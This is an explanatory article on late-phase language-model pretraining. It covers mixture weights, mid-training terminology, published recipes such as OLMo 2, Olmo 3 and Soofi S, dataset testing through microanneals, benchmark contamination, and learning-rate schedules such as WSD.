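# Annealing, mid-training and changing data mixtures in language-model pretraining

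## What is a data mixture, and what changes late in pretraining?

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each piece of text that might come next. Developers train it on trillions of words from web pages, books, scientific papers and computer code, and they call the longest part of this training pretraining. Near the end of pretraining, many developers now raise the share of mathematics, code, instructions and other curated data, meaning text that they selected or wrote for its quality or for a particular skill. They usually also reduce how much each training step changes the network. The late phase is this last part of pretraining, whatever the developer calls it. IBM Research's *How an extra training step can unlock AI’s reasoning power* describes it as "routine, if mysterious".

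### Loss, updates and mixtures

Before training starts, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position in the text the model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the training program then looks up the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The lower that probability, the higher the penalty. The average penalty over a text of $T$ tokens is the next-token loss, also known as cross-entropy:

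$$\ell_\theta(x) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

$\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the billions of adjustable numbers inside the network. If the model gave the right token a probability of one half, the penalty for that token is 0.69, and if it gave one in a hundred, the penalty is 4.6. The formula is the same for a proof, a recipe or an advertisement, and it gives a false sentence the same weight as a true one of the same length.

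To lower the loss, the training program computes the gradient, which is the direction in which a change of the parameters would raise the loss fastest, and moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction. Writing $J$ for the loss that training is trying to reduce, one gradient update is

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta\,\nabla J(\theta_k)$$

The learning rate, $\eta$, sets how far the parameters move. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2026) uses this plain rule for its theoretical analysis. In practice, developers prefer refinements such as AdamW, which adjusts the step for each parameter based on recent gradients.

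Each update uses a gradient computed on a batch, a small sample of the trillions of tokens in the training text. OLMo 2, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a useful example because Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025), in *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, released its data and training recipe in full. For the 7-billion-parameter version, a batch held 1,024 sequences of 4,096 tokens, or about 4.2 million tokens.

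A data mixture is the proportions of training data drawn from different sources. Each source's share is its mixture weight. In the first stage of OLMo 2's training, filtered web pages had a weight of 95.2%, code 2.1% and a collection of academic papers 1.5%. Wikipedia, mathematics and other sources made up the small remainder. A source's weight need not match its size, because developers can go through a small collection several times or leave most of a large one unused.

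Now write $L_i(\theta)$ for the model's expected next-token loss on text from source $i$, and $w_i$ for the weight of that source. A token in a batch comes from source $i$ with probability $w_i$, so the expected loss over the whole mixture, the population loss, is a weighted sum:

$$J_w(\theta) = \sum_i w_i\,L_i(\theta), \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

The gradient of $J_w$ is the same weighted sum of the per-source gradients. If developers double the weight of code, the code gradient counts twice as much in the average update, and the combined weight of the other sources falls by the same amount that code's weight rises. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a late phase that drew half its tokens from the old pretraining mixture and half from a new curated corpus. The population loss in that phase was therefore half the loss on the old mixture plus half the loss on the new corpus. Keeping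 general data in a later phase is called replay.

### The order of the stages

Training once had two high-level stages, pretraining and post-training, but developers have since put others between them (Wolfe, 2026, *Notes on Midtraining*). A common order today starts with general pretraining on mostly web text, in fairly short sequences to save computation. Next comes the late phase, followed by long-context extension, in which developers train on longer sequences so that the model can use more text at once. The last stage is post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant by fine-tuning it on example answers and by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs.

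The middle of this order is not fixed. Mo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Mid-Training of Large Language Models*, collected the stages and token counts that developers had disclosed, and some of their entries look like this:

| Model | General pretraining | Next stage | Stage after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 30 trillion tokens | late phase, 5 trillion | long context, hundreds of billions |
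| Apple Foundation Model | 6.3 trillion | late phase, 1 trillion | long context, 100 billion |
| Llama 3 405B | most of 15 trillion | long context, 800 billion | late phase, 40 million |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.8 trillion | long context (32K tokens), 60 billion | long context (128K tokens), 60 billion |

Llama 3 reverses the usual order of mid-training and long-context extension, and the survey lists no separate late phase for DeepSeek-V3. The LLM-jp team did both at once. Its late phase ran for 1.26 trillion tokens, the first 0.84 trillion on sequences of 4,096 tokens and the rest on sequences of 16,384 and then 65,536, with the same half-and-half mixture throughout. *EngGPT2* (2026) started mid-training from a model that could already handle long contexts. Some evidence supports this order. In more than 500 controlled experiments on existing open models, researchers at IBM Research found that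 mid-training worked best after long-context extension.

### What the late phase changes and what it leaves alone

*ReMiT* (2026) describes two changes that usually happen together late in pretraining. The data shift from large volumes of general web text to a smaller, higher-quality mixture, and the learning rate falls quickly to nearly zero. For OLMo 2, Walsh and colleagues lowered the learning rate linearly to zero. The rate normally falls by the end of a run whether or not the data change, and developers use several schedules for this, including one that holds it constant for most of training and lowers it only at the end. Context length also often changes, as it did in the LLM-jp run.

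Mid-training uses the same loss formula as earlier pretraining. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes mid-training as keeping the next-token objective, while post-training introduces objectives of its own. This is true even when the purpose sounds like post-training. For example, the project behind *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) aimed to make safe behaviour a basic capability of the model, and used the ordinary next-token loss on specially written text. Some of that text consisted of conversations between a user and an assistant, including the assistant's reasoning.

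The architecture, meaning the arrangement of the network's layers and connections, usually stays the same too. LLM-jp-4 kept its architecture, its tokenizer and the main setting of its position encoding (the method that marks where each token stands in the sequence) while its context grew sixteenfold. However, Tu and colleagues count structural adjustments for long contexts as part of mid-training. Wolfe describes a clearer exception in Composer 2, a coding model from the company Cursor, whose developers added layers for predicting several tokens at a time while they continued its pretraining. The parameters also carry over, so the late phase changes a network that has already trained on trillions of tokens.

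### A confusion of names

"Annealing" comes from metalwork, where it means heating a metal and letting it cool slowly. In training, it first suggests a falling learning rate, but developers have since extended the term to data. Wolfe uses annealing the mixture to mean changing how often training samples each source. *ReMiT* treats "annealing" and "mid-training" as two names for the same stage. "Cooldown" is based on the same metaphor and also has more than one meaning. IBM Research says some developers used it for a final step that lengthened the context, while the conference slides for *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* use it for the last part of pretraining, where mid-training usually happens.

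Walsh and colleagues trace the term "mid-training" to two sources from 2024, though they note that training in several successive stages is older. The first is OpenAI's product announcement *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024), which concerned custom models for business customers. For Harvey, which makes a legal tool, OpenAI added the equivalent of 10 billion tokens of case law through what it called "domain-specific mid-training". The word was new enough that a customer asked on OpenAI's developer forum, in a thread titled *Blog post of April2024*, what it meant and whether it was a kind of double fine-tuning. The second source is the *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024) by Abdin and colleagues, who used the word for the stage in which they gave the Phi-3.5 models more multilingual text and more long documents. Neither passage mentions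 the learning rate, whereas lowering it to zero is half of the mid-training recipe in OLMo 2, a year later.

Two surveys from October 2025 tried to clarify what mid-training means but defined it differently. Tu and colleagues define it by position and purpose, as a stage between pretraining and post-training that strengthens chosen skills while preserving general ones. They distinguish it from ordinary multi-stage pretraining. Mo and colleagues define it by technique, as a series of "annealing-style phases" that refine the data, adjust the learning rate and extend the context. Their definition includes long-context extension, so a run like Qwen3's has two mid-training phases.

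Mid-training is hardest to distinguish from continued pretraining, because the computation is the same. Liu and colleagues distinguish the two by replay of general data, and say that mid-training becomes continued pretraining if the weight on that data falls to zero. Tu and colleagues add that mid-training continues the learning-rate dynamics of the original run. Wolfe says that continued pretraining usually starts from a finished model, often somebody else's, while mid-training is a planned part of the original run, though he concedes that the boundary is blurry. The experiments in *Safety Mid-Training* would count as continued pretraining under Wolfe's distinction, since they start from the published Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models. *Safety Mid-Training* instead defines mid-training by size, as roughly ten times a typical fine-tuning run and a hundred to a thousand times less than pretraining.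 But sizes vary widely. The larger of the paper's two corpora holds about 198 million tokens, and LLM-jp-4's mid-training, reported in the same month, was more than six thousand times as long.

"Data curriculum" is the broadest term. As Liu and colleagues explain, curriculum learning originally meant training a network on examples of gradually increasing difficulty or diversity, and it now covers nearly any deliberate ordering of training data. A late phase is a coarse curriculum because it orders whole mixtures but not the individual examples within them. *PRISM* (2026), a study of mid-training, still describes the use of terms as inconsistent.

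A LessWrong poster asked in *When and why did training become pretraining* why there should be "pretraining" and "post-training" but no "training". Steven Byrnes answered that "pretraining" made sense around 2018, when researchers trained a network to predict text only as preparation, then replaced its output layer and trained it for the real task, such as detecting spam. The term stayed in use after that practice changed. The poster has a point, because by the formulas above a late phase is simply more training, with the same loss and update rule but new values for $w$ and $\eta$.

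### A small example

Those new values can matter a lot. In a run of 4 trillion tokens followed by 50 billion curated ones, the curated part is about 1.2% of the total. With OLMo 2's batch size, the first part takes about 950,000 updates and the curated part about 12,000.

Suppose the long part uses OLMo 2's first mixture, in which mathematical web pages and code for mathematical proofs together make up 0.6%. That supplies 24 billion tokens of mathematics. For the short part, take one of the mixtures that Walsh and colleagues tried out before settling on a final recipe, with 23.9% mathematics. That supplies another 12 billion. A third of all the mathematics in the run thus arrives in the last eightieth of it. (These are counts of tokens. How much each token moves the finished model also depends on the learning rate, which is falling all the while.)

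The switch raises the weight on mathematics in the weighted sum from 0.006 to 0.239, about a fortyfold increase. Suppose that at the switch the model's loss is 1.2 on mathematics and 2.4 on everything else, with no differences within either group. Its population loss is then 2.39 under the old mixture and 2.11 under the new one. The quantity that training is meant to reduce has fallen by more than a tenth without any change to the model's parameters.

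After the data mixture changes, the model is still trained to predict the next token with the same loss formula, but $J_w$ is a different function of the parameters. Its slope, which the updates follow, is different, and its lowest point quite possibly is too. Liu and colleagues describe training as a sequence of phases, each with its own data and its own $J$.

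## What do developers add in the late phases, and how do they choose it?

Few developers publish the mixture weights of their late phases. Walsh and colleagues published them for OLMo 2, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives them for the next generation of that family. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) lists every source behind Soofi S, which a publicly funded German consortium trained between March and May 2026. *MiniCPM* (Hu, Tu and colleagues, 2024) charts the late mixture of two small Chinese-English models. Other reports give token counts and describe the data but state few of the shares. These include *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) and *Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which covers a small model from the video platform Bilibili.

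### The published mixtures

| Model and year | Tokens before | Tokens in the late phase | Main sources in the late phase | Learning rate in the late phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM (2024) | about 1 trillion | up to about 100 billion | old mixture plus instruction data, school textbooks, coding problems (shares shown only in a chart) | exponential decay |
| Llama 3 405B (2024) | 15.6 trillion in all | 40 million, as printed | extra high-quality code and mathematics | linear to zero |
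| OLMo 2 7B (2024) | 3.9 trillion | 50 billion, three runs averaged | filtered web 47%, mathematics 21%, instructions 17%, Wikipedia 7%, papers 6% | linear to zero |
| OLMo 2 13B and 32B (2024–25) | 5 and 6.06 trillion | 100 billion (three runs) and 300 billion (one run), averaged | at 100 billion: web 50%, mathematics 18%, instructions 17%, papers 10%; at 300 billion: web 52%, papers 19%, mathematics 11%, instructions 11% | linear to zero |
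| Olmo 3 (2025) | up to 5.9 trillion | 100 billion | web 27%, code 20%, mathematics 19%, questions and answers 14%, reasoning traces 8%, instructions 6%, PDFs 5% | falling |
| Soofi S (2026) | 20 trillion | 6.58 trillion | English web 36%, code 16%, German 15%, reasoning 12%, instructions 9%, academic text and Wikipedia 6%, mathematics 5% | down to 1% of the peak over 5 trillion, then constant |
| Index-1.9B (report 2026) | 2.4 trillion | 400 billion | more books, encyclopedias, papers and science, plus instructions | down to 1% of the peak |

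The Llama 3 figure of 40 million tokens is probably a misprint. Each batch held 16 million tokens by then, so 40 million would be only two or three updates. Meta's developers averaged several checkpoints from this phase, which would hardly be possible with so few updates. They used 40 billion tokens when they tested new datasets in a similar way, and they may have meant 40 billion here too.

For MiniCPM, Hu and colleagues report 5,000 steps, or 20 billion tokens, but in their formula this is how long the learning rate takes to halve. The late phase probably ran longer, since they count about 1 trillion tokens before it and 1.1 trillion in total. The Index recipe is probably older than its report, because Li and colleagues compare the model almost entirely with others from 2023 and 2024.

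Late phases have grown for some models but not all. Soofi S's late phase made up about a quarter of its training run and used roughly as many tokens as the whole training of OLMo 2 32B. The late phases of Qwen3 (5 trillion tokens) and LLM-jp-4 (1.26 trillion) are also on this larger scale, but the Allen Institute for AI kept Olmo 3's to 100 billion.

A longer late phase does not necessarily change the mixture more. In OLMo 2 7B, the switch moved about half of the total weight from one kind of source to another. In Soofi S it moved about 16%, mostly from English web text to German (7.2% to 15.3%) and instruction data (3.5% to 8.5%). The share of mathematics fell slightly, from 6.0% to 5.2%. Droste and colleagues had already put about 1.57 trillion tokens of instruction-type data into the first phase and trained on some of the mathematics four times. The late pool still contains about 1.03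 trillion tokens of code, 330 billion of mathematics and 0.93 trillion of instruction-type text, some of which is listed under reasoning in the table.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not published the length of the late phase for their flagship models or the share of each kind of data in it. According to Droste and colleagues, most developers who release weights disclose little about their training data beyond the total token count. Li and colleagues report that public documentation rarely states whether pretraining included instruction data. The rest of this section therefore mostly covers developers who chose to be open, and outsiders cannot check how closely the strongest models follow the same recipes.

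### What the added text looks like

Ettinger and colleagues label about 57% of Olmo 3's late mixture as synthetic, meaning that a program, usually another language model, wrote or rewrote it. For one mathematics dataset, they had the Qwen3 model rewrite web pages with mathematical content as cleaner text, which gave 5.6 billion tokens. For another dataset, GPT-4o mini turned discussions from academic forums on Reddit into multiple-choice questions. The mixture also includes reasoning traces, which are long worked solutions, false starts included, from models such as GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. In half of the documents in one large code source, the developers moved a piece from the middle to the end, so that the model learns to fill gaps in a program as well as continue it.

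Developers choose some of this material to address a specific weakness. The early OLMo 2 models made arithmetic mistakes in otherwise sensible solutions, so Walsh and colleagues generated 11 million tokens of plain calculations such as "77 * 14 = 1078". They also asked GPT-4o to write mathematics problems suited to different invented people, such as a machine-learning researcher, because a model given the same request repeatedly tends to write the same few problems.

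Developers filter the remaining web text more strictly than in the first phase. One of the filters for OLMo 2 was a classifier trained on more than 400,000 web pages that Llama 3 70B had scored for academic content and polish. It rates pages from 0 to 5. Walsh and colleagues first kept pages rated 3 or higher, which left 5.8% of the web data, and then tried a threshold of 2, which left 20.3%. The looser filter did better on three of the four benchmark averages they looked at, and they adopted it.

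Ettinger and colleagues kept web pages and PDFs in the late mixture for a different reason, so that the new data wouldn't be too unlike what the model had already seen. This is replay as described in the previous section, except that the replayed pages are the best-rated ones rather than a representative sample of the old mixture.

### Testing one dataset at a time

A full late phase takes too much compute to repeat for every candidate dataset, so developers test each one in a smaller version. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes Meta's method, which started from an 8-billion-parameter model halfway through its training. Meta gave 30% of the weight to the new dataset and 70% to the default mixture, and lowered the learning rate linearly to zero over 40 billion tokens. It found this more efficient than running a scaling-law study for each small dataset, which would mean training a series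 of models of different sizes and extrapolating from them.

Walsh and colleagues made the test much smaller and called it a microanneal. They took the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model at the end of pretraining, mixed the candidate data with roughly the same amount of general web text, and trained the model on that small mixture while lowering the learning rate to zero. Their 19 microanneals used 130 billion tokens in total, fewer than three full runs of 50 billion tokens each would use.

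They judged the results on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and on a sample of 200 of the 1,319 test questions in GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems. Before any microanneal, the model answered 28.5% of the 200 questions correctly.

Walsh and colleagues' first mixture contained about 200 million tokens of mathematics. The score rose to 63.5% when mathematics made up about a third of the run, and to 61.0% when it made up little more than a tenth. They concluded that a small share of specialised data is enough. The score was 66.0% when they repeated the same mathematics twice, and 65.0% when they repeated it four times.

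The clearest result came from TinyGSM, a collection of synthetic word problems with answers in Python code. Training on an annotated version of the code lowered the score to 25.0%. When the developers had another model rewrite the problems and answers as ordinary prose, the score rose to 65.5%, and using the rewritten data twice raised it to 70.0%. The underlying problems were the same, so the difference came from how the solutions were written.

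A sample of 200 questions can support only some of these conclusions. A model that would get 65% right in the long run could easily score anywhere from 58% to 72%. The rise from 28.5% to 63.5% is 70 extra correct answers, which is too large to be luck. The gain from repeating the data twice is five extra answers, which is quite possibly luck.

Comparing a microanneal to the model it started from can also mislead, because the run adds web text and lowers the learning rate as well as adding the new dataset, and any of these can change the score. Ettinger and colleagues therefore introduced a control for Olmo 3. In the standard version, one run uses 5 billion tokens of the candidate data and 5 billion of web text, and a second uses 10 billion tokens of web text alone. The difference between their scores is a fairer estimate of what the dataset contributes. They still report results for mathematics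 datasets relative to the starting model, without this control.

For mathematics, the developers used 80 microanneals to assess 25 sources, and kept five. The tests also ruled out most of NVIDIA's synthetic web collection, a popular dataset. The developers kept only the subset with varied questions and answers, because all the others did worse than natural web text.

Ettinger and colleagues considered licensing as well as benchmark scores when choosing data. SwallowCode, an existing collection of rewritten Python programs, raised scores on the programming benchmark HumanEval by 10.3 points. They recreated the dataset so they could release it under a permissive licence, and used their version, although 5 billion tokens of it raised the score by only 5.0 points.

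### Testing whole mixtures

Datasets that help on their own can interfere with each other. The Reddit questions raised MMLU by about 3 points over the web-only control but lowered GSM8K and HumanEval scores. Ettinger and colleagues therefore combined promising datasets in full 100-billion-token trial runs, which they call integration tests. They also briefly instruction-tuned the resulting models to see whether improvements lasted into post-training.

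The developers ran five rounds of this and report results for three. The average benchmark score rose from 49.7 in the first round to 50.7 in the third and 53.1 in the fifth. After instruction tuning, the averages were 35.2, 35.3 and 37.3, so the third round's gain over the first had almost vanished, while most of the fifth round's remained. The five rounds used at least 500 billion tokens, not counting microanneals, so choosing the data took several times as much training as a single run of the phase.

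The developers also trained on two deliberately lopsided mixtures to see what they were trading away:

| Mixture | Mathematics | Code | Science multiple choice | Other multiple choice | Open-ended questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without mathematics, code or reasoning traces | 27.5 | 11.9 | 66.3 | 78.1 | 72.5 |
| Without question-answer or instruction data | 60.8 | 35.6 | 62.5 | 69.6 | 65.9 |
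| Final mixture | 57.3 | 31.2 | 66.4 | 77.4 | 73.1 |

Ettinger and colleagues could have made their model better at mathematics and code, but it would have scored 4 to 8 points lower on everything else. They describe the final mixture as a "healthy balance". That is a reasonable view, but it is a judgement about what the model is for, because experiments can't determine how many points of general knowledge are worth giving up for a point of mathematics.

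The developers also used benchmark scores to choose the format of the data. Chat models use special markers to show where each speaker's turn begins and ends, and the developers tried including these markers in the instruction data. The model began to produce them in its answers, and its GSM8K score fell from 49.4 to zero, mainly because the scoring program could no longer find the answers. With ordinary text in place of the markers, the score was 46.0. The final mixture separates the turns with blank lines.

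Developers can also use benchmarks to decide when to stop training. Droste and colleagues lowered Soofi S's learning rate over 5 trillion tokens, saw that the curve was still fairly steep at the end, and trained for another 1.58 trillion tokens at a constant low rate. They then ran a final decay to zero over 0.3 trillion tokens but discarded the result because it brought no clear improvement on benchmarks.

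### Small models and regression

Developers can use trial runs to compare a handful of mixtures, but several dozen sources can be combined in too many ways to test them all. Ettinger and colleagues used a statistical method to choose the main pretraining mixture of Olmo 3. They first trained many tiny proxy models of 30 million parameters on 3 billion tokens each, using a different random mixture for each model. As a rule of thumb, they trained five proxy models per source or topic, so 24 web topics call for about 120.

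Models this small get many benchmark questions right only by chance, so counting correct answers would reveal little. The developers measured bits per byte instead, which is the loss on the benchmark text converted to bits and divided by the length of the text in bytes. Lower is better, and small models already differ on it. For each benchmark task $j$ they then fitted a regression that predicts the bits per byte, $\hat b_j$, from the mixture weights $w$. The last step is to search for the weights with the lowest predicted average over all $m$ tasks:

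$$\min_{w}\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\hat b_j(w)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \sum_i w_i = 1,\quad w_i D \le r\,n_i$$

$D$ is the number of tokens in the planned run, $n_i$ is the number available from source $i$, and $r$ is the number of times the developers are willing to repeat a source, here about four to seven. This limit matters a lot for small sources, such as the 3.7-billion-token Wikipedia collection in OLMo 2. Seven passes over that collection would fill only 0.4% of a 6-trillion-token run, but a single pass would fill about 7% of a 50-billion-token late phase.

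Data collections keep changing while a model is in development, and repeating the whole procedure each time would be wasteful. Ettinger and colleagues instead froze the mixture they had already found and treated it as one source, so they only had to balance it against the new data. They settled the proportions of the web topics first, then the programming languages, and finally the topics of the scientific PDFs, which arrived late.

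In a test with 1-billion-parameter models, the resulting web mixture improved the average by 0.056 bits per byte over the natural proportions. It made 13 of 54 tasks worse, none of them by more than 0.035. When the developers applied the same web-topic weights in the late phase, they saw no gain over the natural proportions and dropped the weights. They relied instead on microanneals, integration tests and their own judgement.

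The same experiments show how much the resulting mixture depends on the choice of tests. When Ettinger and colleagues optimised for question answering, mathematics and code in turn, they got a different mixture each time, and each favoured the skill they had selected for. Developers choose the late-phase mixture in the same way, but less formally. They decide which benchmarks matter, try out data, and keep what raises the scores. These choices set the weights in the training loss.

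### Teaching to the test

Critics can object that a mixture chosen this way will make a model good at benchmarks and not much else, and developers have given them ample evidence. A benchmark usually comes with a training split, which anyone may train on, and a test split for measuring the result. OLMo 2's late mixture includes the GSM8K training split, 7,924 copies of GSM8K training problems with all the numbers changed, and billions of tokens of synthetic problems in the same style. Walsh and colleagues list a better GSM8K score among the goals of mid-training.

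Other developers do much the same. Ettinger and colleagues took the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, and generated 100 similar problems from each. Droste and colleagues included paraphrased training splits of 25 benchmarks, in English and German. These splits make up about 0.05% of the late pool, or 3.3 billion tokens.

Training on a benchmark's training split is allowed, but it changes what the score measures. A model that has practised on thousands of similar questions has a much easier task, because it doesn't have to work out from a few examples what kind of answer is wanted. Meta's developers therefore left the training sets of common benchmarks out of Llama 3's late mixture. When they tested adding the GSM8K and MATH training sets, the 8-billion-parameter model improved by 24.0% on GSM8K and 6.4% on MATH, but the 405-billion-parameter model barely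 changed. This suggests that the practice raises small models' scores most, and so is most misleading when comparing them.

Li and colleagues trained a second version of Index-1.9B with the same number of parameters and the same schedule, but filtered all instruction-like data out of its corpus. It averaged 50.61 on six general benchmarks, while the main model averaged 64.92. They describe instruction data as inflating benchmark scores, which may be too harsh. Training on many questions and answers may have taught the main model something useful, or only what an exam answer looks like, and we cannot tell which from the averages.

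Contamination, where questions from the test split itself get into the training data, is more serious. To find such questions for Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues wrote a program that takes short runs of consecutive words from each document at regular intervals and looks them up in an index of benchmark text. When it finds a match, it checks the surrounding words and removes the document if enough of them also match. They focused on the last stages of training because earlier research suggested that models memorise most strongly near the end.

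They found a lot of benchmark data, including complete validation or test splits in some sources, often with the same template text around every question. Much of it came from existing public collections, including FLAN, a set of older language tasks rewritten as instructions, which supplied a sixth of OLMo 2's 50-billion-token mixture. Walsh and colleagues had run their own, simpler filter over FLAN. The new program also needed several attempts. Its first version missed SQuAD, a reading test, because of a processing error, and mishandled DROP, another reading test, because DROP's questions are short and refer to a separate passage.

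To measure the effect, Ettinger and colleagues ran the full 100-billion-token phase twice, with and without the contaminated documents. Scores on DROP, SQuAD and a set of mathematics problems were substantially higher with contamination. Part of that difference may come from ordinary practice on training questions, which the filter also removed (more than 60,000 for DROP alone). On a set of hard programming problems, the model scored close to zero either way. GSM8K had leaked completely, but the model did better on it when trained without the leaked text. The developers of another open model, Marin, had seen the same result and attributed it to the leaked questions being formatted differently from the test.

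Leaked questions do not always raise a score, and a developer cannot tell in advance when they will. The filter matches words, so it catches a copied problem but not a new one with the same structure and different numbers. The 100 variations on each MATH problem therefore pass through it, as intended.

Held-out tests address that worry better. Walsh and colleagues set aside several benchmarks that they did not look at while choosing data. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the late phase raised scores by between 3 and 6 points on three of them: AGIEval (a collection of human entrance exams), a harder version of MMLU, and the trivia benchmark TriviaQA. They conclude that the gains largely carry over to unseen tests, and these results support that conclusion.

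For GSM8K, the developers used 200 questions during development and kept the other 1,119 for the final evaluation, where the score rose from 24.1% to 67.5%. The reserved questions show that the model did not simply memorise the 200, but they come from the same benchmark as the training problems in the mixture and have the same style and difficulty. A gain of 43 points, compared with 3 to 6 points elsewhere, is about what one would expect from a model trained for this particular benchmark. The model probably improved at mathematics in general too, but by less than its GSM8K score suggests.

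Droste and colleagues had problems with both safeguards. They disclose a contamination incident in four of their paraphrased datasets, and their headline averages exclude a group of held-out benchmarks that they withdrew. Their programming results also call for some caution. Soofi S beats the next-best open-source model in their comparison by 10.8 points on HumanEval and by 7.4 on MBPP, another widely used set of short Python tasks. But on LBPP, which they describe as a contamination-aware coding test, it scores slightly below Olmo 3 32B, at 31.0 compared with 32.1.

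## How much does late data count when the learning rate is falling?

Developers usually introduce curated data while lowering the learning rate, so each update on it changes the parameters less than earlier updates on ordinary web text did. But what the model learns from it also fades less, because fewer updates follow. Which effect matters more depends on the schedule, and common schedules differ more than tenfold in the weight they give the last tenth of the data.

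### Why developers lower the rate

The gradient from a single batch points only roughly in the direction that would lower the population loss, because it includes noise from whichever documents happened to be in the batch. A high learning rate makes progress faster, but the noise keeps the weights from settling. Lowering the rate lets them settle but slows progress.

Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Straight to Zero*, begin with a standard bound that separates these effects. Suppose the loss is convex, meaning bowl-shaped, with its lowest point at $\theta_*$. After $t$ updates at a constant rate $\eta$,

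$$\mathbb{E}\left[L(\theta_t)-L(\theta_*)\right] \;\le\; (1-\eta\mu)^t\,\lVert\theta_0-\theta_*\rVert^2 + \eta\sigma^2$$

Here $\mu$ measures how curved the bowl is and $\sigma^2$ is an upper bound on the variance of the gradient noise. The distance from the starting point $\theta_0$ matters less with every update, and it fades faster when $\eta$ is large. The noise term $\eta\sigma^2$ stays the same throughout training unless $\eta$ is reduced. This is a reason to start with a large $\eta$ and end with a small one.

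A language model's loss isn't convex, so the bound is only a guide, but experiments agree with it. In *Straight to Zero*, Bergsma and colleagues trained models of 610 million parameters on 20 tokens per parameter, trying six peak rates for each schedule. The best validation loss was 2.711 with a constant rate, 2.590 with a cosine decay to a tenth of the peak, and 2.571 with a linear decay to zero. Decaying to zero helped more in longer runs. With smaller models, it did worse than stopping at a tenth of the peak when they trained on 2 tokens per parameter, but 1.6% better at 200. This makes sense if the starting point matters less in a long run and noise becomes the main obstacle.

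### Cosine, WSD and the shape of the decay

For years most developers used a cosine schedule. After a short warmup, in which the rate rises from zero to its peak $\eta_0$, the rate at update $t$ of $T$ is

$$\eta(t) = \eta_0\left(\frac{1+\alpha}{2} + \frac{1-\alpha}{2}\cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\right)$$

where $\alpha$ is the final rate as a share of the peak, often 0.1. The formula contains $T$, so developers have to decide how long to train before they start. If they stop early, the rate is still too high, and if they want to go on, they have to raise it again, which usually costs them some performance.

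Warmup-stable-decay (WSD), which the developers of MiniCPM introduced under that name, avoids this. The rate rises during warmup, stays constant for most of the run, and falls only at the end:

$$\eta(t) = \begin{cases}\eta_0\,t/t_w & t < t_w\\ \eta_0 & t_w \le t < t_d\\ \eta_0\,f(r) & t \ge t_d\end{cases}\qquad r = \frac{t-t_d}{T-t_d}$$

Warmup ends at $t_w$ and the decay starts at $t_d$, so $r$ runs from 0 to 1 during the decay. The function $f$ sets the shape of the decay. Common choices are a straight line, $f(r)=1-r$, and the curve $f(r)=1-\sqrt{r}$, which drops steeply and then flattens out. MiniCPM used an exponential curve, and some developers have cut the rate in one or more steps. Developers can keep training at the constant rate for as long as they have data and compute, and branch off a decay whenever they want a finished model.

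Grigorev (2026), in *IMU-1*, compared cosine and WSD schedules on a model of 70 million parameters. The cosine run and a WSD run that decayed over its last 20% both ended with a training loss of 3.125. Decaying over 30% gave 3.172, no decay gave 3.188, and decaying over 10% gave 3.234. A short decay should not leave a model worse off than no decay, and other researchers find that it helps a great deal, so the differences between these runs are probably largely noise and the exact tie partly luck. Grigorev used a newer optimizer, NorMuon, for most of the parameters.

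MiniCPM's developers found that a warmup-stable-decay (WSD) schedule matched cosine when the decay covered 10% of the tokens, but that 2.5% was too short. In the *Straight to Zero* experiments, the best WSD run beat the best run with decay to a tenth of the peak, but its loss was about 0.84% higher than that of a run whose learning rate fell linearly throughout. WSD would need significantly more compute to close that gap, because long runs bring diminishing returns. WSD also still requires some planning, because the best constant rate is lower for longer runs.

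### The river valley

With WSD, the loss stays above that of a cosine run and hardly seems to improve during the long constant phase, then drops sharply in the last 10–20% of training. Wen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, explain this by picturing the loss as a valley with steep sides and a river running gently downhill along the bottom.

A simple case has only two parameters:

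$$L(x,y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\gamma y^2 - x$$

The river is the line $y=0$, and the loss falls slowly along it as $x$ grows. Each update moves $x$ forward by exactly $\eta$. Meanwhile noise throws $y$ up one hillside and then the other, and the steep slope keeps pulling it back. For a real network, Wen and colleagues define the river as a curve on which the gradient points in the direction where the loss surface is flattest. They then prove, for a straight river with noise only across the valley, that after $k$ updates at a constant rate the expected loss is approximately

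$$\mathbb{E}[L(\theta_k)] \approx L_{\text{river}}(\eta k) + C\,\eta\,\sigma^2$$

$L_{\text{river}}(\eta k)$ is the loss on the river at the point the model has reached downstream, and $C$ grows with the number of steep directions. A model trained at ten times the learning rate gets ten times as far downstream, but it also bounces around ten times as high above the river. Decaying the learning rate at the end quickly removes the extra height without undoing the progress downstream. The sharp drop in loss therefore comes mostly from progress made during the constant-rate phase, which the noise had been hiding.

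The model also keeps moving downstream during the decay. How far it moves depends on the sum of the learning rates, so a straight-line decay to zero moves it half as far as the same number of updates at the constant rate. In standard WSD, developers who want to train further go back to the last model before the decay, which discards this progress. Wen and colleagues instead continued from the decayed model at the full rate, and got a lower loss for the same compute in models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters.

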